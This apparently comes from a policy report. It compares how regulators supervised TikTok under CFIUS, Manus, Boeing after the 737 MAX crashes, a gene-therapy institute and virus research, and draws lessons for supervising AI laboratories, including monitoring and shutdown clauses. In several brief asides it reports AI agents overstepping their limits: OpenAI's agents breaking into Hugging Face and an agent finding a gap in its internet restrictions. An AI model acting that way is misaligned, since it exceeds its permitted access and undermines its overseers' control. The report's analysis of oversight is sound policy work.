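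At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six. In 2024 they made 79 and imposed five civil penalties, according to the law firm Wiley Rein. A six-week government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 may explain part of the drop. Still, most companies under an agreement had no official visit in 2025, so the system relies heavily on company reports and private monitors.

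### The 2020 order against TikTok

ByteDance, a company based in Beijing, bought the video app Musical.ly in November 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok the following year. CFIUS did not send its first questions until October 2019. It began a formal review in June 2020, found two sets of proposals from ByteDance insufficient, and referred the case to President Trump on 1 August. On 14 August he ordered ByteDance to sell everything that supported TikTok's American operations and to give up its American users' data. This chronology comes from a declaration by David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024).

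Trump had also used the main sanctions statute to ban certain transactions with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked that ban before it took effect because it exceeded his powers. ByteDance also challenged the order to sell. In February 2021 an appeals court paused that case so that the new Biden administration could negotiate, and the government did not enforce the order in the meantime. ByteDance still owned TikTok four years after Trump ordered the sale, even though the order used the president's strongest power over foreign ownership.

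### The agreement that TikTok proposed

The negotiations produced a draft in August 2022, which was 90 pages long according to Fortune (2024). Under the draft, TikTok's American data and daily operations would go to a new subsidiary with three directors, none with ties to ByteDance. The government would approve the directors and senior managers, and the subsidiary could not hire people who had worked for ByteDance.

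Oracle, an American cloud company, would store American users' data and inspect TikTok's source code. ByteDance's engineers would continue to write the code, but Oracle would review each update at a centre it ran before the update was released. Oracle would also build the finished app and deliver it to the app stores, as CyberScoop reported, so that inspectors would know the code they had read was the code on people's phones. A second code inspector, an independent monitor and two auditors would check the arrangement. The government could impose fines and order Oracle to stop downloads and updates, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch".

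Ama Adams, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray (2023), considered the inspection rights and the outside monitor fairly typical, but had never seen an agreement go so far in setting up a structure with allegiance to the United States.

TikTok's lawyers say the government stopped substantive negotiations once it had the draft, but Newman lists several meetings and requests for information over the following months. Both sides agree that in March 2023 officials told ByteDance that the draft was not enough and that they would accept only a sale to a trusted buyer, with development of the code and algorithm moved out of China.

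### Why officials thought they could not enforce it

The size of the software was the most obvious problem. ByteDance told officials in 2022 that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines, about 40 times as many as Microsoft Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if nobody changed it, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

Reading every line of code would not have been enough anyway. TikTok's "heating" feature lets employees push a chosen video to more users. An employee could use the same code to promote a singer or, on instructions from Beijing, a political message. The results would look normal too, because political videos also become popular without help. Newman saw a similar problem with the draft's terms allowing some data to go to China for engineering and business purposes. He argued that monitors would see a transfer but could not tell whether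 its purpose was legitimate.

He contrasted this with a Chinese-owned business near a military base. The government can require such a business to have fences, a guarded entrance and a visitor log, which a third party can check against camera footage. He knew of no equally clear line for TikTok, because the app depended on the very activities that worried officials.

According to Newman, the kill switch also allowed only a temporary stop, and only for a specific list of breaches, such as using code that Oracle had not reviewed. Officials could not have used it merely because they suspected that China was reading the data or influencing the algorithm. The government would have had to discover the danger in time, and ByteDance could then have contested each step.

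The draft agreement therefore depended on trusting ByteDance, and officials had little trust in the company. Chinese law can compel ByteDance to help the state's intelligence services and forbid it to reveal that it has done so. ByteDance had already put parts of the draft into effect voluntarily, including the new subsidiary, when *Forbes* reported in December 2022 that the company had fired four internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists.

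Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department representative on CFIUS who gave evidence for TikTok, thought the draft would have worked. He argued that Newman put too much weight on reading code. Oracle would also control the network, decide who could log in, and record the traffic, and it could block any unexpected connection to ByteDance. The recommendation algorithm would run in Oracle's cloud and be trained there under the new subsidiary's control. In his view, the code review was meant to stop outsiders from secretly manipulating the algorithm, and inspectors could do that without understanding every recommendation it makes. He added that officials would have seen more of TikTok's operations than of any other large social network's.

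Simkins is more convincing on data than on content. Access controls can keep most user records away from Beijing without anyone having to read 2 billion lines of code. They are less useful against an approved employee who promotes a video for a hidden reason, although the draft provided for audits of promoted content. Outsiders cannot fully judge the dispute because the government blacked out parts of Newman's declaration as classified.

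### The 2024 law and the Supreme Court

In April 2024, Congress made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the sale ruled out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The second condition went well beyond the 2022 draft, which would have let ByteDance keep writing the code.

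In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law burdened free speech but accepted it as a way to stop China from collecting the personal data of 170 million Americans. They did not decide whether fear of hidden manipulation would have justified the law, or whether the proposed agreement would have worked. They held that the law was valid because it was not substantially broader than necessary, even if a milder remedy might have been enough.

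The Supreme Court emphasised the "inherent narrowness" of its TikTok ruling, which rested on the app's size, the data it gathers and its exposure to a foreign adversary. Congress could not rely on most of that reasoning if it passed a law against an American AI company after an accident.

### Who controls the algorithm now

President Trump, who returned to office the day after the deadline, put off enforcing the law while his administration negotiated. On 25 September 2025 he issued an order accepting a proposed joint venture as a qualified divestiture. According to Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*, the order limited ByteDance's share to 20% and required a new board and rules to protect Americans' data.

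The deal closed in January 2026, with the approval of the American and Chinese governments. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each took 15%, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%, according to a memo from TikTok's chief executive that TechInformed reported. Outlook Business reported that a seven-member board would control the company.

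Control of the algorithm is divided. So (2026) reported in *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* that Oracle supervises how the algorithm trains on American users' data. But Trivium China (2026) reported that, according to the chief executive's memo, ByteDance would keep the algorithm's intellectual property and license it to the joint venture for a fee. TikTok's existing American companies, outside the joint venture, keep the advertising and shopping businesses.

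The licence is hard to reconcile with the ban on "any cooperation" over the algorithm. ByteDance could perhaps hand over a copy and have nothing more to do with it, but someone would then have to write the frequent updates a recommendation system needs. The statute leaves the decision to the president, so his finding was enough for the deal to proceed.

The TikTok deal looks much like ByteDance's own rejected plan, according to Gordon (2026) in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported that critics also saw Oracle's role as a repeat of that plan. The change of ownership matters because ByteDance can no longer give orders as the parent company. It would have owned the whole subsidiary in 2022 and now holds under a fifth of the venture. But if ByteDance still supplies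 code, Oracle has the same reviewing job that it once expected to take three years.

### China's order on Manus

China used its own ownership review against an American buyer in 2026. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had Chinese founders and an office in Beijing. In mid-2025 it closed the office, moved its engineers to Singapore and became a Singaporean company, according to Chatly's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2 Billion Manus AI Acquisition*. Meta announced in December that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

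In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began investigating whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with the rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the authorities barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the top planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The decision came in a one-line statement that did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

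The statement cited no specific law. The law firm O'Melveny infers that officials relied on China's measures for the security review of foreign investment, because the office that administers them issued the order. In the firm's reading, the measures still applied after Manus moved to Singapore, because a company's founders, core technology or research facilities can tie it to China. The order called Manus a "project" rather than naming a legal entity, which suggests that officials were more interested in the people and technology than in where the company was registered. Meta said the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

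Apart from the travel bans, officials published no limits on what Manus's staff could do or what Meta could keep, even though Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products. The Decoder reported that a resale, or a return to the earlier investors, looked most likely. By May Meta was preparing to reverse the purchase, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. Meta can hand back shares and delete code, but its engineers will still know how the product works. A government has a much better chance of preventing a transfer of AI technology before the sale than of reversing it afterwards.

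The Decoder also reported that observers saw the order as a bargaining chip before a meeting between Xi Jinping and President Trump. The two governments had also negotiated over TikTok's future. When politicians can trade a security restriction for something else, lifting it is poor evidence that anyone has removed the danger.

### Which terms would suit an AI laboratory

CFIUS may impose conditions only for a risk that arises from a foreign investment, so it could not have taken over supervision of OpenAI just because the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents would have been just as dangerous if every shareholder had been American. If a laboratory already had a mitigation agreement and the accident breached it, CFIUS could reopen the deal. Otherwise the government would need a new statute, or a settlement like Cruise's federal consent order, to impose similar terms. The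 table gives an assessment of how well each would work.

| Term | Purpose with a foreign owner | Use at an AI laboratory after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Approved director or board observer | Keeps the owner out of sensitive decisions | Would work, if the person understands the research and sees the incident reports |
| Approved security officer | Enforces the agreement from inside | Would work, especially with authority to stop a test |
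| Limits on access | Keep the owner's staff away from technology | Would work for model weights and test systems, with limits based on a person's job rather than nationality |
| Audits, inspections and an independent monitor | Check that the business is separate from its owner | Would work, with access to the laboratory's logs and unreleased models |
| Government consent to changes | Controls, for example, where the company stores data | Could cover new training runs, but would slow research and need expert officials |
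| Limits on contact with the parent company | Stop the owner from giving secret instructions | Little use without a foreign owner |
| Forced sale | Removes the owner | Little use, because the buyer would acquire the same models and the same weaknesses |

An American laboratory should be easier to trust than ByteDance in one respect, since no foreign government can secretly order it to break the agreement. Newman explained that the Defence Department makes similar agreements only with companies it believes will comply to keep profitable contracts. That reasoning applies less easily to an AI laboratory, which also profits from finishing its next model quickly. Cruise depended on its regulators for permission to operate, but still left out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

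### Inspecting software that keeps changing

An AI laboratory would be harder to inspect than TikTok. AI tools could now review TikTok's source code far faster than Oracle expected to in 2022, but an inspector cannot tell what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation by reading its billions of weights. Training also keeps changing those weights, so a test on Monday is only partial evidence of how the model will behave on Friday. And the same ability can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. A model that finds security flaws for a customer uses much the same skill as one that breaks into a stranger's server.

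An agreement would therefore work best with rules like Newman's fence and guarded entrance. Inspectors don't need to understand the model to check whether training computers can reach the internet, who has copied the weights, and how quickly a stop order takes effect. These barriers are less reliable than a fence, since an agent at OpenAI found a gap in its internet restrictions in September. Inspectors would have to keep trying to break through them, because a description or one successful test would soon be out of date.

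A shutdown clause for an AI laboratory could also improve on the kill switch in TikTok's draft agreement, which depended largely on officials proving a listed breach. That is difficult when the company understands the system far better than they do. The clause could instead require a run to stop whenever the logs are incomplete or the monitor cannot account for an agent's actions. The laboratory would then have to explain the gap before restarting, and officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. False alarms would delay its research, but it could reduce them by keeping better records.

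## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes: years of state supervision

The treatment of Boeing after two fatal crashes shows what long supervision can achieve under fairly good conditions, since a finished aircraft is much easier to inspect than an AI model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded the 737 MAX, took over the final check on each new one, and later limited how many Boeing could build. It returned the last of those checks to Boeing in July 2026, more than seven years after the second crash. Midway through this period, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight.

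### The crashes and what Boeing withheld

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The MAX was a new version of an old design, with larger and more efficient engines. The engines made the nose pitch up in certain sharp turns at high speed, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor repeatedly set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

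Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in high-speed turns that airline passengers would not normally experience. It later extended the system to much lower speeds, including those around take-off and landing. According to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing told the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft met safety standards about this change, but not the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted that group to require only a computer course, which a pilot could finish in hours. Simulator training would have cost airlines far more and made the MAX harder to sell.

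Boeing has admitted that in November 2016 its chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed in a simulator that MCAS was working at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". It has also admitted that the two men knew from then on that the training group had outdated information, concealed the change from the group, and had it delete MCAS from the report that determined what airlines put in their manuals.

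The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an appeals court ruling in the later criminal case, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The system's design also contributed, because it let bad readings from a single sensor control the tail.

### The grounding

China was the first country to ground the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. The American ban lasted 20 months, according to Daily Times. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could not repeatedly override the pilot. Airlines had to modify and test each aircraft, and pilots had to train in a simulator. China did not let the MAX fly again until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

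The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, found that the agency had broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk after the accidents, HSToday reported. The finding is not very reassuring, because that process had left the MAX in service after the first crash.

Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during the retesting, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. The aircraft was grounded at the time, and the company was under intense scrutiny.

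### Company employees who do the regulator's checks

The FAA approves aircraft in stages. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build it reliably, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. Boeing employees in a specially authorised unit do much of this work for the FAA. They carry out inspections, decide what to do about parts that don't match the design, and sign airworthiness certificates. Boeing pays them, but they represent the FAA, and the company must let them work without pressure.

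The FAA adopted the current form of this system in 2009, partly to reduce its own workload. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a commentary that supports delegation, compares about 400 FAA certification engineers with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Historically, the FAA assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers directly to the company. Without delegation, the agency would need far more staff or much more time to approve aircraft.

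Delegation probably did harm indirectly, by leaving the FAA with too little knowledge of its own, which made its officials less likely to notice when a briefing left something out. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reported that, according to the inspector general, the FAA had an incomplete understanding of Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS and supervised the delegated unit poorly. The inspectors' dependence on Boeing for their careers is also a weakness of delegation, but the employees who hid the change to MCAS belonged to a different team, which supplied information to the FAA's training group.

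On 26 November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing sign airworthiness certificates for the MAX. The FAA said it would sign them itself until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes". On 15 February 2022 it also stopped letting Boeing sign certificates for the 787, because of production defects such as gaps in the fuselage. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority.

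DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that, almost five years later, the FAA still had no criteria for returning Boeing's authority. View from the Wing, drawing on the inspector general's findings, says FAA officials tried to return it in August 2023 even though problems in 737 inspections were increasing. It also says they based the case for the 787 on only three inspections. The managers behind a request to expand Boeing's authority did not know that the FAA was investigating complaints of undue pressure on the company's inspectors.

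### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers had removed four bolts during a factory repair and never put them back, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

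Only FAA staff could sign MAX certificates, so one of them must have certified this aircraft with bolts missing. When workers remove a part, Boeing's rules require them to create a record, which stays open until someone has reinstalled and inspected the part. Boeing does not ask the FAA for a certificate while such a record is open. In this case nobody had created one, so no quality inspection took place when workers closed the plug, according to NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Taking back the signature changed who read Boeing's records, but the FAA still relied on them.

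The FAA had not been idle. In the three fiscal years to 2023 it carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing's 737 and 787 plants and suppliers, when its own rules required 54. The inspector general found several reasons why so many audits missed so much:

- Inspectors mostly chose for themselves what to audit, and often picked processes they already knew.
- They seldom came outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times.
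- Final assembly of the two aircraft involved more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no full list of those it had checked.
- Boeing had data on which areas and shifts produced the most faulty work, but inspectors at the 787 plant did not ask for it when they assessed risk there.

The NTSB said ineffective FAA inspections and audits contributed to the Alaska Airlines door blowout. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (Fox Business, *NTSB blames Boeing, FAA in terrifying Alaska Airlines door blowout*).

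### The production cap and the staged return

The FAA briefly grounded similar aircraft for inspection and then limited MAX production to 38 a month. Boeing had reached more than 50 a month before the 2019 grounding. The cap addressed a cause of the defects that audits had not, which was that aircraft moved down the line with work unfinished. Workers then had to complete that work later and out of order, sometimes by removing parts already installed. Boeing's assessments between 2021 and 2023 had identified this as a risk, but according to the Justice Department, senior executives prioritized keeping aircraft moving.

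The FAA returned both freedoms in steps.

| Date | Who signs certificates for new aircraft | Monthly limit on MAX production |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The FAA, for every MAX and 787 | 38 |
| September and October 2025 | The FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks, for some aircraft | 42 |
| May 2026 | No change | 47 |
| July 2026 | Boeing, for every MAX and 787 | No change |

Boeing had to pass what it calls a "capstone review" with the FAA before each production increase. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing plans to keep raising its monthly rate by five aircraft about every six months. By September 2026, slow wing production had replaced the FAA's limit as the main constraint and was keeping Boeing from settling at 47 aircraft a month (Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Boeing hopes to reach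 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

The FAA used a sensible method for airworthiness certificates that it could have tried years earlier. From 29 September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's signed them in alternating weeks. The agency said this would free its own inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA (2025)). After eight months of data, it reported "comparable production quality findings" regardless of who had signed, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing sign all the certificates (FAA (2026)).

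The comparison shows that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's at the last stage of production. Either group might still miss a defect that isn't in the records, as the FAA did with the bolts. Boeing also knew which weeks its own inspectors were responsible for. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how close the two sets of findings were.

### The prosecution and the dispute over a monitor

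The Justice Department supervised Boeing separately, through a criminal case. On 7 January 2021 it charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA's training group and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the families of the dead, and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty. It also promised a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The agreement did not require an independent monitor.

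The door plug blew out two days before the three-year agreement was due to end. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached it. Boeing had appointed its first global compliance chief and trained staff to be open with regulators, but had not properly extended its compliance programme to its factories. It had received hundreds of reports of employees wrongly "stamping" work, or certifying a step as complete. In April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 plant in South Carolina. Boeing relied on those stamps in its assurances to the FAA, so a false stamp could lead it to make a false statement to the government.

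Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected that it sidelined the court in choosing and supervising the monitor, and that the choice had to follow the Justice Department's diversity policy (OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024)). The deal would also have let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor.

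The families who had opposed the plea deal as too lenient succeeded in blocking it, but the next deal was weaker. After President Trump took office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). In May 2025 it agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. A compliance consultant replaced the monitor.

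The consultant has some independence. Boeing proposes a candidate, but prosecutors must approve the choice, and the consultant must report apparent crimes directly to them. However, the agreement prohibits the consultant from reviewing the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions. The department explains that the FAA is responsible for engineering. That division of labour is reasonable in principle, but the door plug failure had shown that the FAA's inspections were not enough. Boeing may also reject any of the consultant's recommendations if it gives reasons, and the consultant's reports are normally confidential.

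In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, O'Connor wrote that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He recalled that the government had recently insisted Boeing could not reform itself without a monitor. He called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had already signed a confession. But he dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, because the law did not let him overrule prosecutors who had acted in good faith.

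A Boeing lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 of the families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Others asked the court to revive the criminal case, but it refused on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to reconsider (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Paul Cassell, the objecting families' lawyer, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now considered it too late. The judges reasoned that Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, so there was nothing left to set aside.

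The new agreement lasts two years from the consultant's appointment, and prosecutors can extend it by up to a year. If Boeing breaks it, prosecutors can bring the old charge again. They had the same power in 2024 but did not take the company to trial.

### Whether supervision improved safety

The grounding seems to have been the most successful of the restrictions. The FAA identified a dangerous system, MCAS, kept the aircraft out of service until Boeing had changed the system, and required the training that Boeing had tried to avoid. The January 2024 accident did not involve MCAS.

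That accident is strong evidence that the supervision of Boeing's factories up to then was inadequate. The authorities had concentrated on what went wrong in 2018 and 2019. Boeing became more careful about what it told regulators, and the FAA signed each certificate, but mechanics continued to leave work out of the records. Neither the FAA nor the Justice Department had made Boeing slow down.

The evidence since 2024 is more encouraging, though most of it comes from the FAA and Boeing, which both have an interest in reporting success. One sign of real change is that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in May 2026 that with its current safety and quality processes, the main MAX plant could not reach 57 aircraft a month, as the company had once hoped. Boeing is opening another production line instead, which suggests that the new procedures do slow production. But in September 2025,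 the same month it let Boeing sign certificates again, the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

The effect of the cap is hard to separate from everything else that changed after the blowout, including most of Boeing's senior leadership. But the cap had an advantage over the audits because it removed some of the pressure to rush, whether or not an inspector was watching.

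### What an AI authority would lack

The FAA could restrict Boeing at every stage without proving fraud or waiting for prosecutors, because airlines cannot fly passengers in an aircraft that lacks a certificate. Robotaxi regulators have similar power through permits, but no American authority has such power over frontier models.

Boeing also had little choice but to cooperate. It had more than 6,200 aircraft on order in April 2026, and new customers would have to wait until the 2030s, so it could survive years of slow production. An AI company that loses six months may find its model obsolete, so it would probably fight a comparable restriction much harder.

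Inspectors can count missing bolts because an approved design specifies where the bolts go, but no such design exists for an AI model. In June, Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether Amazon's jailbreak was a serious defect. MCAS is a closer parallel to AI models than the bolts are. The software did what Boeing had built it to do, but its behaviour was dangerous when a sensor failed, and the FAA did not recognise that danger until people had died.

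The FAA had hundreds of engineers and decades of experience with aircraft, and it still depended on Boeing's knowledge. The EU's AI Office is much smaller. An AI authority would almost certainly have to let a laboratory's employees, or assessors the laboratory pays, do some of the checking. Just as the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks in issuing airworthiness certificates, the authority could repeat a share of the safety tests itself, without telling the laboratory which ones. It might also adapt the FAA's cap on 737 MAX production by limiting how many agents a laboratory runs at once until the laboratory can monitor all of them.

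Such an authority would also need records that don't depend on someone remembering to make them. Boeing's mechanics kept no record of opening the door plug, so nobody knew to inspect it. OpenAI had a similar gap before the Hugging Face intrusion because it had not applied its monitoring system to the tests.

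## Research halted after accidents: gene therapy and dangerous viruses

In two biomedical cases, American officials stopped research itself, which few restrictions on AI companies have done, whereas Boeing kept building aircraft through most of its years under supervision. In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, halted all of one institute's gene-therapy trials after a volunteer died, using a legal power that covers anyone who tests a new drug on people. In October 2014 the government stopped paying for certain experiments on dangerous viruses after mishaps at its own laboratories. This pause was only a condition on public money.

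### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he took part in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. Doctors gave the volunteers a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene they lacked. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009), the virus set off an immune reaction that made Gelsinger's organs fail. He died on 17 September.

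The institute stopped that trial immediately, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy Responds to FDA* (2000). FDA inspectors arrived at the end of November and found 18 violations, as Ciment (2000), in *Gene therapy experiments put on “clinical hold*, reported. The FDA (2002) later set out its findings in a notice to the institute's director, James Wilson:

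- The trial's own rules required it to stop after one severe reaction, but it continued after two earlier volunteers had severe liver reactions.
- The researchers enrolled people whose test results should have excluded them.
- They did not tell volunteers that a monkey given the same treatment had developed a life-threatening clotting disorder.
- Less than six weeks before Gelsinger died, Wilson assured the university's ethics board that there had been no serious adverse effects.

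Wilson conceded that the consent forms should have mentioned the clotting disorder. Like Cruise's regulators, the ethics board had relied on information from the people it was supervising.

### The hold on eight drug applications

On 21 January 2000 the FDA put the institute's eight applications to test experimental drugs on "clinical hold", which barred the institute from starting or continuing any of the trials. The FDA had inspected only one of the eight, but it wrote in its letter that poor oversight of that trial raised "substantial concerns" about the others, and that their volunteers would face an unreasonable risk (FDA, 2000).

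The letter also set out how the institute could end the hold. The institute had to submit a monitoring plan that named the people responsible. For each study, it had to confirm that the researchers had followed the rules, or report every failure and its correction. The trials could resume only after the FDA told the institute that its answers were satisfactory. The export order that Anthropic received in June 2026 came with no such list of conditions.

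According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the institute admitted some lapses but argued that they had not caused the death. That argument did not address the FDA's reason for the hold, which was the danger to future volunteers. BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000) reported that in early March the agency rejected the institute's response and extended the suspension indefinitely. That May the university ended the institute's human trials and confined it to laboratory and animal research. According to *Penn Settles Gene Therapy Suit*, a press report from that autumn, FDA investigators then found serious lapses in the animal research as well.

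The FDA took four months to impose the hold, and the institute's other trials were under no such restriction in the meantime. California suspended Cruise in three weeks, but the FDA's hold was broader, and the agency did not have to prove that anything had gone wrong in the other seven programmes.

### The settlement and the field's recovery

Gelsinger's family sued and settled in November 2000 for a confidential sum (Fox, *Gelsingers, UPenn settle suit*, 2000). Later that month the FDA began proceedings to bar Wilson from testing experimental drugs. The bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn called this a "death penalty, of sorts, for researchers" (*FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000).

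The federal investigation ended in February 2005 with civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005). The university paid $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of Wilson's collaborators worked, paid $514,622. The government alleged that both institutions and the researchers had made false statements to the FDA, ethics boards and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, but none of them admitted this.

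Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years. After further training, he could work on one clinical study at a time for three years, supervised by an outside monitor paid by the study's sponsor or grant holder. Another monitor would oversee any of his animal research that could affect human safety and report to the NIH and the FDA twice a year. Because he had not worked with human volunteers since January 2000, he was unable to sponsor trials for about ten years in total. Two collaborators accepted lighter restrictions for three years.

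None of this stopped Wilson's laboratory research. His group turned to designing safer viruses for carrying genes. One of them, AAV9, is the basis of Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The authorities preserved much of the value of Wilson's work by keeping him away from patients but not from his laboratory.

Gene therapy "lost steam" after the death but had regained some standing by 2005, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn settles gene therapy lawsuit* (2005). The hold probably contributed little to the slowdown, because it applied to only one institute. The death itself frightened volunteers everywhere and exposed a problem with the viruses researchers were using.

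### The 2014 pause on virus research

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The term entered public debate in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on bird flu, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. Supporters want to learn which changes would make a virus more dangerous before those changes occur in nature. Critics fear that a laboratory worker will catch an altered virus without noticing and carry it out of the lab.

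In 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in separate incidents. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, so these were near misses, like most of the AI cases. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or easier to spread among them through the air.

Officials chose these three viruses because they spread through the air and could cause a pandemic. The funding pause therefore did not cover anthrax or make anyone handle it more carefully, even though an anthrax mishap had helped to prompt the pause. The choice was defensible because the mishaps showed that even respected laboratories made careless mistakes, and officials applied that lesson to the experiments where a mistake could do the most damage.

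In November, the U.S. Government (2014) published a set of answers that explained more exactly which research was restricted. Researchers could continue to monitor influenza outbreaks, test natural viruses, study isolated genes and run computer models, as long as they did not make a virus more dangerous. Work under government contracts had to stop, but scientists who already had grants were only asked to pause, so even some publicly funded research could legally continue.

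The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected by the pause. The final number was 21, and 10 of them later received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The head of the funding agency could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Nearly half the projects passed that test, so either the pause had covered a lot of essential work or officials applied the test loosely.

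### The rules that followed

The government had planned to finish its review and adopt a new policy within a year, but it took more than three. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). At the same time, the health department introduced a new review for proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Researchers had to convince a panel that no safer method would answer their question equally well. The panel also considered whether the potential benefits justified the risks.

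Francis Collins, then NIH director, did not regard this as "a particularly significant change". Scientific American reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a prominent critic of the experiments, called it "a small step forward" because it at least created a formal process.

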